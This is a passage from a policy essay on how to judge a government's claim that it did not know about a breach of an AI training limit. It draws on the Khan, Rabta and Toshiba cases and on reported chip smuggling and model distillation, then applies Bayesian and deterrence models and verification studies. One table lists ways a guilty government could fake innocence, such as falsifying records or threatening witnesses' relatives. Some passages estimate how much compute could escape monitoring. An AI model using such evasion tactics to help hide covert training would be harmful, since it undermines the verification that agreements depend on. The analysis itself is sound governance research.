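Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the Pakistani state laboratory that received the magnets, but he also led a network of middlemen and factories in several countries that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American officials showed President Pervez Musharraf detailed evidence against him. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said there was "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government (PBS, 2004). He had reportedly agreed to speak in return for assurances that he would not be prosecuted.

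Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He insisted that "no government official or military man was involved", according to China Daily (2004), although he also said that three officers were among the 11 people still detained.

The evidence against Musharraf's account is substantial but comes largely from people with something to gain. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* reasoned that Khan could not have operated without some help from the soldiers who guarded the nuclear sites. Khan had reportedly told an investigator that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs knew and approved of his help to North Korea. An American defence official recalled that another army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, had warned in January 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get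 enough American support. Beg denied trying to help Iran.

Benazir Bhutto told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that those who had violated the policy were "hiding behind the scientists". But by Khan's account, the transfers to Iran began while she was prime minister, so she too had a reason to blame the army.

There was also evidence that Khan acted for himself. He had become rich, and his network reportedly earned $100 million from Libya alone. Musharraf had forced him out of the laboratory in 2001, reportedly because he kept meeting suspicious people in Dubai.

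The Bush administration said it had no evidence that Pakistan's top officials were complicit. It found too little evidence to trigger American non-proliferation laws, but its officials also said they had not asked to question Khan. It called the investigation an internal Pakistani matter, according to The Washington Times (2004). Yourish and D'Souza noted in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* that the White House raised no public questions about the army's role, and linked its restraint to the war in Afghanistan and the campaign against al-Qaeda. The administration was also giving Pakistan $3 billion in aid over five years.

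In private, George W. Bush was not convinced by the cooperation that his officials were praising in public. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005), declassified in 2025, records him telling Vladimir Putin that he kept asking Musharraf what Khan had said under questioning. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush said. He doubted Musharraf's candour, but that does not mean he believed Musharraf had approved the sales.

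The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, published a study of Khan's network in 2007. The institute's director, John Chipman, told reporters that Khan had been both a government representative and an independent businessman, Dawn reported. The state had authorised his purchases for Pakistan's own bomb, while the sales to Libya were almost entirely private.

This account seems the most plausible, so no single answer covers the whole network. Khan later withdrew his claim of sole responsibility, and Musharraf's spokesman called Khan's new allegations lies, according to Fox News (2015). In 2011 the Washington Post published what appeared to be a 1998 letter from a North Korean official describing a $3 million payment to Pakistan's army chief. The general called it a fake, and nobody has settled whether it is real.

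### Bonn's denials about Rabta

On 1 January 1989 the New York Times reported that Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company in the Black Forest town of Lahr, had helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta. American officials had already raised the matter with Chancellor Helmut Kohl the previous November. Libya said the plant made medicines. The West German government at first said it had no evidence against the company, and officials who examined the firm's books reported nothing illegal.

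Within about two weeks the government dropped its denials and conceded that there were serious grounds for suspicion, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. In February Kohl's chief of staff, Wolfgang Schäuble, gave parliament a chronology of what the government had been told. West German agencies had received reports about Libya's chemical weapons plans since 1980, and in 1985 the embassy in Moscow had passed on a report that named Imhausen.

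After that, the West German government could say only that nobody had acted on the warnings. Imhausen had certainly tried to deceive officials by disguising the project as a factory in Hong Kong. A subsidiary of the state-owned industrial group Salzgitter drew up some of the plans, and its managers said they had believed the Hong Kong story. In June 1990 a court sentenced Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison. No evidence emerged that the government had wanted Libya to have the plant.

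No treaty at the time forbade Libya to make chemical weapons, so the company had broken German export law rather than an international ban. The case still shows how a careless first denial can make a later one harder to believe. Kohl's ministers may well have been unaware of Imhausen's work before the Americans told them, but they had already dismissed a true accusation by the time they needed people to believe this.

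### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

In 1987, foreign governments mostly believed Japan and Norway when the two countries blamed their own companies for sales to the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine had shipped the Soviet Union eight large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied computers to control them. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, an informal arrangement among Western countries to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine had told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler type of machine.

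A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. The Japanese ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the allegation and accepted its denial. Japanese officials repeated the denial when the Americans pressed them in 1986. The Japanese government acted only after Norwegian investigators found evidence in Kongsberg's files, and police arrested two Toshiba Machine managers in May 1987.

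Washington blamed the Japanese and Norwegian governments for lax control, but few Americans suggested that either had ordered the sales. Both countries depended on the US Navy for protection against the submarines that the machines would improve, so they had no sensible motive. Their lack of motive was better evidence of innocence than anything their officials said, and Norway's ownership of Kongsberg did not outweigh it.

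The governments were believed, but their companies were still punished. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The chairman and the president of Toshiba, which owned half of Toshiba Machine, resigned. In 1988 Congress barred US government agencies from buying from Toshiba or Kongsberg for three years, with some exceptions, and banned imports from the subsidiaries most directly involved. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave the two managers suspended sentences.

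### Smuggled chips and copied models

The closest parallel in AI is a series of American accusations in 2025 and 2026 that Chinese developers trained models on smuggled chips or copied American models. The developers allegedly broke American export rules and American companies' terms of service, neither of which China ever agreed to.

The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the evidence is in the American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek said that its training data included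 web pages containing text from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them on purpose.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around export controls. The official also accused the company of helping China's military and intelligence services. Nvidia replied that, as far as it knew, DeepSeek had used lawfully bought chips. In February 2026 another American official said that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred from China.

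The US administration has mostly blamed companies and smugglers rather than the Chinese state. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale, but he did not say that Beijing had ordered it. Prosecutors have charged individuals and trading firms. A House of Representatives committee went further in April 2025, portraying DeepSeek as closely tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

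Beijing's spokesmen have called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of abusing export controls to hold China back. Beijing has not said that its companies acted without its knowledge. It responded similarly to the hacking charges, but in this case it also regards the chip controls as illegitimate, so it has no reason to disown a company for evading them. It could not dismiss a limit it had signed as illegitimate.

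American chip policy has also followed other interests. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

### Evidence, interests and repairs

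If penalties had followed the evidence of official knowledge, Pakistan would have fared worst and Japan best. Almost the opposite happened.

| Government | Signs that officials knew | What it did once exposed | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1996 | CIA director's judgement; state-owned seller | Reportedly removed an official; made a pledge; later issued export rules | Froze export loans for about three months; no sanctions |
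| Pakistan, 2004 | Khan's reported statements; army control of nuclear sites | Confined and pardoned Khan; passed an export law; let no foreigners question him | Continued aid; sanctioned Khan and his associates in 2009 |
| West Germany, 1989 | Intelligence reports from 1980; embassy report in 1985 | Prosecuted managers; published a chronology; toughened export law | Criticised Bonn; no sanctions |
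| Japan, 1987 | A tip-off that the ministry failed to pursue | Arrested managers; stopped the firm's exports to communist countries for a year; lengthened sentences | Three years of sanctions on the companies |
| Norway, 1987 | State-owned supplier | Investigated Kongsberg and closed its trading arm; tightened controls | Three years of sanctions on the companies |

The accuser's interests explain much of this. Washington needed Pakistan's army against al-Qaeda and wanted China's market. In 1987 the United States had a huge trade deficit with Japan, and many members of Congress wanted a reason to be angry with a Japanese exporter. Toshiba drew far more of their anger than Kongsberg did. Spreading bomb technology to Libya and North Korea was at least as dangerous as selling the milling machines, so the machines' direct threat to American sailors doesn't seem to justify the harsher response.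 The pattern is suggestive at most, because it rests on only five governments, all in well-known cases.

Arrests and new laws helped the accused governments, mainly by reassuring others about the future. Pakistan's 2004 law, for example, provides for up to 14 years in prison, according to NTI. A US diplomatic cable from October 2008, published by Dawn, credited Pakistan with the law and a new export control office, but also mentioned foreign criticism that it had prosecuted nobody in Khan's network. None of these measures showed whether the army had known about the sales, because a government that had approved a breach could pass the same law after getting caught.

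Witnesses and records are more useful for judging what a government knew. The 2007 study of Khan's network argued that publishing his confession and details of the investigation would ease suspicion of the Pakistani state. Pakistan maintained that it had shared its results with the relevant authorities, and some of its defenders said it owed nobody more because it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*. Bonn, by contrast, released Schäuble's chronology. This embarrassed the government but made the rest of its account easier to accept, since a government hiding an order would have had good reason to keep its files closed.

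China's excuse in 1996 would be much harder to use for an AI breach. Einhorn found it credible largely because $70,000 of magnets could pass as routine business. The 350,000 chips in the opening example would cost about $10 billion at roughly $30,000 each, more than 100,000 times as much as the magnets. Einhorn also warned that the excuse would become less believable if Beijing kept failing to stop sales that Washington had pointed out, because the neglect would then be almost a conscious policy.

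The settlement would also be harder to copy. Washington could overlook the magnet sale in exchange for a promise about future sales, partly because Pakistan already had the bomb technology and could probably make such magnets itself. After a forbidden training run, the company, and perhaps its government, would still have the model despite any promise not to do it again.

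## How to weigh a government's claim that it did not know

An innocent government accused of breaching an AI limit would say that it had not known about the training run, but most guilty governments would say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can measure how weak it is and show what else a government would have to do before its denial deserved much belief.

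### What a denial is worth

To apply Bayes' rule, an analyst lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability. The analyst then multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true. Finally, the analyst divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the revised probabilities.

Suppose the accuser's analysts start with a 0.2 chance that the government directed the run, a 0.3 chance that it tolerated it, and a 0.5 chance that it did not know. The figures in this example are illustrative. For simplicity, the example leaves out the case where the government knew but could not stop the run.

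Now suppose the government denies involvement. An innocent government would certainly do so, and suppose a guilty one would do so 95% of the time. Multiplying each explanation's earlier probability by the chance of a denial gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the government did not know, and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the two guilty explanations combined. The denial therefore raises the probability that the government did not know from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.51.

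In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled crises in which a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. He found that statements a government can make without giving anything up can still change what another state believes about its intentions. But this only works if some kinds of government would avoid making the statement. Nearly every accused government wants its denial believed, so the accuser learns little from a bare denial. A denial is more useful when it contains details the accuser can check, such as who leased the chips and when.

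### What cooperation adds

Suppose next that the accuser asks the government to allow prompt access to the data centre and prosecute those responsible. A government that directed the run has a 0.1 chance of agreeing, because inspectors might find its orders. One that tolerated the run has less to hide, so it has a 0.3 chance of agreeing. An innocent government has a 0.8 chance.

| | Directed | Tolerated | Unknown |
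|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Chance of access and prosecution | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Product of the two | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Probability if the government cooperates | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Probability if it does not | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.51, so the probability that the government did not know is 0.40 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.78. If the government refuses, the analyst uses the chances of refusal instead (0.9, 0.7 and 0.2), and that probability falls to about 0.20. The response to one request therefore separates the two cases far better than any number of denials could.

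An innocent government might still refuse an inspection, because the building could also hold military data or because its voters resent foreign inspectors. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons by the 2003 invasion, but its years of obstructing inspectors had helped convince other governments that it did. In the example, a government that refuses has a one in five chance of being innocent.

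The accuser must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A government that opens the building will probably prosecute as well, so the example treats the two actions as one piece of evidence. Multiplying by a separate figure for each would treat them as unrelated and make the analyst too confident.

### A reputation for control

The starting probabilities depend on how closely the accuser thinks the accused government controls its companies. For a government with a reputation for close control, the analysts might start at 0.4 for a directed breach, 0.4 for a tolerated one and 0.2 for an unknown one. If the chances of cooperation under each kind of breach are the same as before, full access and prosecution raise the probability of an unknown breach to 0.50, and a refusal lowers it to about 0.06.

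So two innocent governments could behave identically, and the accuser would probably believe one and be evenly split about the other. To raise the accuser's probability that it is innocent to 0.78, the government with the reputation for control would need to offer evidence about 14 times as likely to come from an innocent government as from a guilty one. In its case, access and prosecution together are only four times as likely.

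Leaders often encourage a reputation for control because it helps them at home, but it makes their true denials harder to believe. The Ant and Manus cases have this effect on Beijing's denials, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models has much the same effect on Washington's. A company or faction that wanted to wreck an AI limit might also find it easiest to do so in a country whose government has this reputation, because the other side would blame the government.

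A reputation for weak control makes a government's false denials easier to believe. Putnam saw the same advantage in claiming to have a small win-set. This advantage gives a government another reason to keep its inspectors weak. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) points out that this weakness may not be the leader's choice, since an official may find it easier or more profitable to inspect less thoroughly.

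### When cheating pays

The earlier example of a government that pleads ignorance showed that a rival's willingness to believe excuses can make cheating pay. A general condition gives the point at which it does. Let b be a government's gain from a secret breach and p the chance that its rival detects it. If the rival accepts the excuse, which happens with probability q, the government pays a mild penalty, m. Otherwise it pays the full penalty, L. Deliberate cheating pays when

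b > p[qm + (1 − q)L]

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. With illustrative values of b = 10, p = 0.6, m = 5 and L = 40, a rival that never accepts excuses imposes an expected penalty of 0.6 × 40 = 24, which is more than b, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the rival always accepts them, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3, well below b, and cheating is worthwhile. The break-even point is q = 2/3, so a rival that accepts 60% of excuses still deters cheating, but one that accepts 70% does not.

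Raising L, the penalty when the rival rejects the excuse, has a limited effect. Doubling it to 80 raises the break-even point to about 0.84, but a government that is sure its excuse will work can ignore L. Better detection has a similar limit, because even if detection were certain, this government would face a penalty of only 5, which is less than the 10 it gains by cheating. Raising m, the penalty when the rival accepts the excuse, works better, because once m exceeds about 17 (10 ÷ 0.6), cheating loses on average however often the excuse is accepted.

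All of this assumes that b, the gain from cheating, is modest. If b were 30, cheating would be worthwhile even if the rival rejected every excuse, because the expected penalty is at most 24. Some people in both governments may think the lead from a much more capable model would be worth at least 30. Leaders who feared the model might put b lower, but they would probably also have agreed to a lower cap, which leaves more to gain by exceeding it.

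Governments seem, at least roughly, to agree to stronger enforcement where the temptation to cheat is greater. Downs and two colleagues studied 50 environmental agreements and compared how much each changed its members' behaviour with how strong its enforcement provisions were. The correlation was 0.74, although Downs admitted that the measure of changed behaviour was crude. Only ten of the agreements specified sanctions, fines or some other definite means of enforcement.

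### Punishing accidents

Rejecting every excuse would deter the most cheating, but it would also punish honest governments. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a company in an honest state secretly breaks the cap. With the same 60% detection rate and full penalty of 40, its government should expect to lose 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 a year. If the government gains only 2 a year from the agreement, it will leave.

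Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so when the price drops, the cause could be secret cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, then resume the cartel.

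In the model's equilibrium no firm cheats, so when the price is low the firms know that weak demand caused it. They carry out the punishment anyway, because each firm would start to overproduce if low prices went unpunished. In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, a punishment comes about once a year and lasts ten weeks. They noted that these figures were close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

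Applied to an AI limit, the model implies that the accuser may have to punish a government even when it believes the government did not know about the breach, because forgiving every accident would encourage governments to arrange them. But only some of the model's assumptions apply to AI.

Green and Porter assume that firms' shared information is an imperfect guide to conduct, which is also true of intelligence about who ordered a training run. They also assume that firms can change only how much they produce, so firms cannot single out one suspect for punishment. A government accusing another of breaching AI limits could, for example by cutting off chip sales to that country. In the model, all information except each firm's own output is public, whereas an accuser might be unable to reveal its best evidence.

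The industry in the model is also stable, so the cartel returns to its original position after each punishment. If two states suspended an AI cap for ten weeks, any AI models their laboratories trained in that time would still exist afterwards. A temporary return to competition is therefore a poor punishment for AI, and penalties that a government can lift, such as export restrictions, fit the model's logic better.

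Lighter penalties are another way to protect honest governments. *Optimal Imperfection?* (Downs and Rocke, 1995) examines how uncertainty at home and abroad shapes the design of treaties, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which had surprisingly weak enforcement. As Downs later explained, governments wanted free trade most of the time but knew that in a severe recession they might be unable to resist their own industries' demands for protection. They could not specify those occasions in advance, and they feared that rivals would abuse an open-ended exception. So they accepted penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough for a government to bear when the pressure at home was exceptional.

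*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) equates such forced violations with Putnam's involuntary defection and argues for handling them through an explicit escape clause. A government under pressure could break the rules for a short time, accept a penalty, and then return to compliance without triggering retaliation. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too heavy, they abandon the agreement. Accepting the penalty also lets a government signal that it intends to comply in future.

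These trade models assume that a violation, like a temporary steel tariff, does limited harm and is visible to everyone. Neither assumption holds for a secret training run. Paying for an escape is also a promise about the future, so it doesn't show whether the government ordered the last breach. The models suit a small breach that the company itself reports, such as a run that exceeds the cap by 2% because engineers miscounted.

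Downs described another option, which is to demand more evidence before punishing but punish more severely. With a low standard of evidence, one false alarm can set off retaliation and counter-retaliation. A higher standard avoids this, but leaders can then be accused of ignoring violations. Opponents would certainly accuse an American president of this for letting a suspicious run pass for lack of proof.

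### Hiding behind other suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who cannot be sure who attacked, or whether anyone did. Because the defender's signal is unreliable, it may perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. Punishing a guilty suspect leaves the defender better off, and punishing an innocent one leaves it worse off. If the difference in value between those two outcomes is set at 1, the defender should punish whenever the benefit of punishing a guilty suspect exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent.

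Under this rule, with a benefit of 0.5, the accuser should punish the first government in the Bayesian example if it refuses access, when the probability of innocence is 0.20, and spare it if it cooperates, when the probability is 0.78. If the government with a reputation for control cooperates, its probability of innocence is exactly at the threshold, so the rule favors neither choice.

Baliga and colleagues found in a model that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. If an AI limit were breached, the suspects would be the company and its government. If the country's AI companies had a record of ignoring regulators, the accuser would be quicker to blame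 the company, which would give the government more reason to order a breach. The analogy is loose, because the model's attackers act separately, while a government and a company can plan a breach together.

Better intelligence can even lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker strikes a quarter of the time when the defender has only suggestive evidence. When the defender learns to recognise a conclusive trace that appears in a quarter of attacks, the attack rate rises to a third, because the absence of the trace makes the defender doubt the suggestive evidence. Similarly, an accuser that sometimes intercepted official orders to laboratories might treat the lack of an intercept as a sign of innocence, which would reward a government that gave its orders in person. The effect depends on the attacker knowing what the defender can detect, so intelligence methods that stay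 secret do not cause it.

Having a milder punishment available can also weaken deterrence. A defender who is unsure will be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one, and attackers will expect this. That conflicts with the trade models' case for moderate penalties. The cheating condition suggests a way to reconcile them. A mild penalty is safe as long as it still outweighs the gain from cheating, which with the earlier numbers means at least 17 rather than 5. The honest government would then face a penalty of 17 for an accident instead of 40. If the gain from cheating is very large, though, no mild penalty will be enough to deter it.

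Baliga and colleagues recommend that a defender commit in advance to punish more harshly after some signals, though perhaps less harshly after very ambiguous ones. They also assume that a defender who knows who is guilty will want to retaliate. That assumption fits AI badly if Washington's treatment of Pakistan and its handling of Salt Typhoon are any guide, since in both cases it held back mainly for other diplomatic or economic reasons. An accused government would take this into account and lower its estimate of L.

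### Signals that cost the guilty more

A costly signal of innocence is an action that would harm a guilty government more than an innocent one. Paying a $1 billion fine is weak evidence of innocence, despite the size of the fine, because it costs a guilty government just as much.

| Response | Why it could cost a guilty government more | How a guilty government could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run within days | It loses a model that it wanted | Copy the partly trained model first |
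| Give inspectors logs and accounts | The records may show orders or payments | Give orders in person; falsify the records |
| Let foreign investigators question engineers abroad | A witness may talk | Send only people who know nothing; threaten relatives |
| Prosecute the company's managers | A defendant may blame officials | Hold the trial in secret; promise a pardon |
| Pay a fine or compensation | It usually doesn't | Pay |

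The cheating condition gives a rough estimate of how much a guilty government must lose by imitating an innocent one for cheating to be deterred. Suppose the accuser always accepts the excuse of a government that cooperates fully, and that a guilty government loses an extra c by cooperating. With the same numbers as before, cheating is worthwhile only if 10 > 0.6 × (5 + c), or c is below about 11.7. If the cooperation demanded would make a guilty government lose more than this, it would deter cheating even though the accuser believed every government that complied.

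A government may lose very little by closing the company's laboratory, putting its founder on trial and expressing outrage. These steps are therefore weaker evidence that it did not know than they seem, even when the company is famous. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Other laboratories can hire the engineers and take over the chips. A country with five strong laboratories could give up one of them and still have the forbidden model, along with most of the people who knew how to build it. Much of the harm would fall on the founder, and an official could reduce it by quietly promising a pardon.

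If governments learned that a prosecution cleared them, guilty governments would prosecute more often, and a prosecution would become weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose the chance of cooperation (access and prosecution) rose to 0.5 for a breach the government directed and 0.6 for one it tolerated, but stayed at 0.8 for one it did not know about. Cooperation would then raise the probability of innocence from 0.50 to only 0.59, instead of 0.78. If guilty and innocent governments cooperated equally often, cooperation would not change the probability.

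The accuser should care less about how severely the government punishes the company and more about what the government gives up control over. An open trial in which the founder can choose a lawyer and speak to foreign investigators is much riskier for a guilty government than a closed trial with a longer sentence. Inspectors who arrive within days can copy records before anyone has time to rewrite them, whereas at Kalaye, Iranian workers had months to remove equipment before anyone took samples. Inspectors can also trace where the chips go next. Destroying the model in front of witnesses is less convincing, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

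The strongest sign that a government did not know about a breach would probably be that it reported the breach before anyone else noticed. A government that had directed the run would rarely report it, because the scheme depended on secrecy, unless it expected to be exposed within days. An innocent government could report the run as soon as its own inspectors found it, but only if it had inspectors looking.

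## Whether an AI company could serve as cover

How much those inspectors would find depends mainly on how much computing power the company used. A very large training run would be very hard for a company to hide from its own government, or for a government to hide inside a company. Either could hide small-scale work fairly easily, but such work is usually less valuable.

### What a breach leaves behind

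Developers build frontier AI systems on clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, had computing power roughly equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 350,000 chips in the opening example would be about half of xAI's total.

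The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large amounts of computing are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they need physical equipment, which can't be copied as data and algorithms can. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", which can leave evidence before the model is finished. Even outsiders can find some of this evidence. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses satellite images and building permits to map American data centres, their power and their owners, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

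Satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are doing, so a government could claim it did not know about a training run there, though it could not claim it did not know about the data center.

The table uses the opening example's assumptions that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that a training run lasts a hundred days. The last two columns are judgements.

| Activity | Chips | Power | Could a company hide it from its government? | Could the government credibly claim ignorance? |
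|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations | 350,000 | 500 megawatts | Its purpose, for a while | Only for a short time |
| Run of 10²⁶ operations | 12,000 | 17 megawatts | Possibly, for some months | Yes, if it had no reporting rule |
| Run of 10²⁵ operations | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts | Probably | Yes |
| Testing a new algorithm | Often 16 or fewer | About 0.02 megawatts | Yes | Yes |

Much algorithmic research belongs in the bottom row. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations were developed and tested with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A similar share needed fewer than 10²² operations, which 16 chips could do in about a week at the table's rate without any government noticing.

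How much a company could gain from such work is disputed. A reader of one proposed agreement guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. MIRI notes that researchers often have to test an innovation on a much larger run before they can rely on it. If so, a company could keep its ideas secret but would have to risk detection by testing them at scale. MIRI's figures come from a single early study with many caveats.

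Further training of released models also leaves few traces. A company can download one of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's published models and train it further without paying for the original run. A cap on training compute would not catch this unless negotiators counted the operations used to train the original model. A ban on certain capabilities might cover it, but a government could then plausibly say it had not known about the work.

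### What the verification studies assume

Three long studies have examined how states could check an AI agreement, and all three are mainly about states that might cheat.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could monitor each other. They recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and hidden sites may be hard to find. Better distributed training methods will also let several sites work together on one run. At known data centres, inspectors could then do "compute accounting", which means checking the operator's records of what its chips did and calculating whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

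Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing 95% of the time. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time. Those 5,000 chips could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, far below the cap of 10²⁷ in the opening example, and would need more than six years to reach it.

Scher and Thiergart thought states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, as long as governments were strongly committed and allowed access. Most of the techniques they reviewed still need years of development, but physical inspections can often replace them.

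*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying. A state determined to cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The human layers could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

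The six layers cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This includes any run that broke the cap in the opening example but excludes most of the small-scale research in the table, partly because Baker and colleagues did not want verification to intrude on ordinary users.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can split training among many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. It concludes that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly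 checked data centre for analysing sensitive information. Satellites and spies could reveal the broad shape of a country's AI industry, but not reliably what its chips were computing.

A company acting alone is much less able to hide a breach than the states in these studies. It does not control customs officers, the police or the power grid, and its own government can search its building without involving a foreign inspector. Tools that could detect a breach by a state should therefore detect one by a company, as long as its government is willing to use them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes should also work better, because employees can resign and talk to the authorities without betraying their country.

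But if the government is behind the company, the tools will reveal the run without revealing who ordered it. A refused inspection is also harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as in nuclear inspections. A private company, though, might refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets, and its government might say it was seeking a court order. Daley adds that when several firms share a run, the accuser has to work out both how much computing they used in total and who was responsible.

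### Chips that private businesses have hidden

Smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips private businesses can move unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That happens to match its figure for xAI. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central guess was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of it. The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000.

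In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent most of them on towards China. Epoch AI puts this at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the charges are true, a few insiders hid enough chips from their own government to matter under an AI limit.

Chip smuggling is an imperfect comparison for a forbidden training run. The smugglers appear to have sold to many buyers, whereas a laboratory would have to bring the chips together or connect them. Selling the chips is also legal in China, so smugglers mostly had to evade one government, but they would have to evade two under an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

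State bodies also sometimes obtain chips through private intermediaries. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. However, 56 chips are far too few for a frontier run.

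### The 2026 debate on covert projects

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. One common objection was that China would sign it and cheat. In MIRI's reply, the writer accepted that some cheating would succeed and guessed that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring.

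At the low end of that range, 10,000 chips would need more than nine years to complete the run in the opening example, using the table's rate, which probably overstates the H100's speed a little. At the high end, 500,000 chips would need about ten weeks. MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, and it would allow sanctions, and ultimately the destruction of data centres, against a country that cheated. It concludes that the hidden chips would probably not be a major concern, but admits that this is hard to predict.

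MIRI also wants to monitor researchers. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and suggests that a few hundred of them are critical. Auditors from both countries could work inside the companies, much as American regulators keep two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. A company with foreign auditors on its premises would be poor cover for its government. However, MIRI has not yet defined the research it would ban, and its plan to watch a few hundred experts assumes that people still do most AI research, which is quickly becoming less true. MIRI warned that verification would be harder once AI systems did more of the work.

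The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a rival proposal called Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China trace nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek continue to train models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of the plan that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

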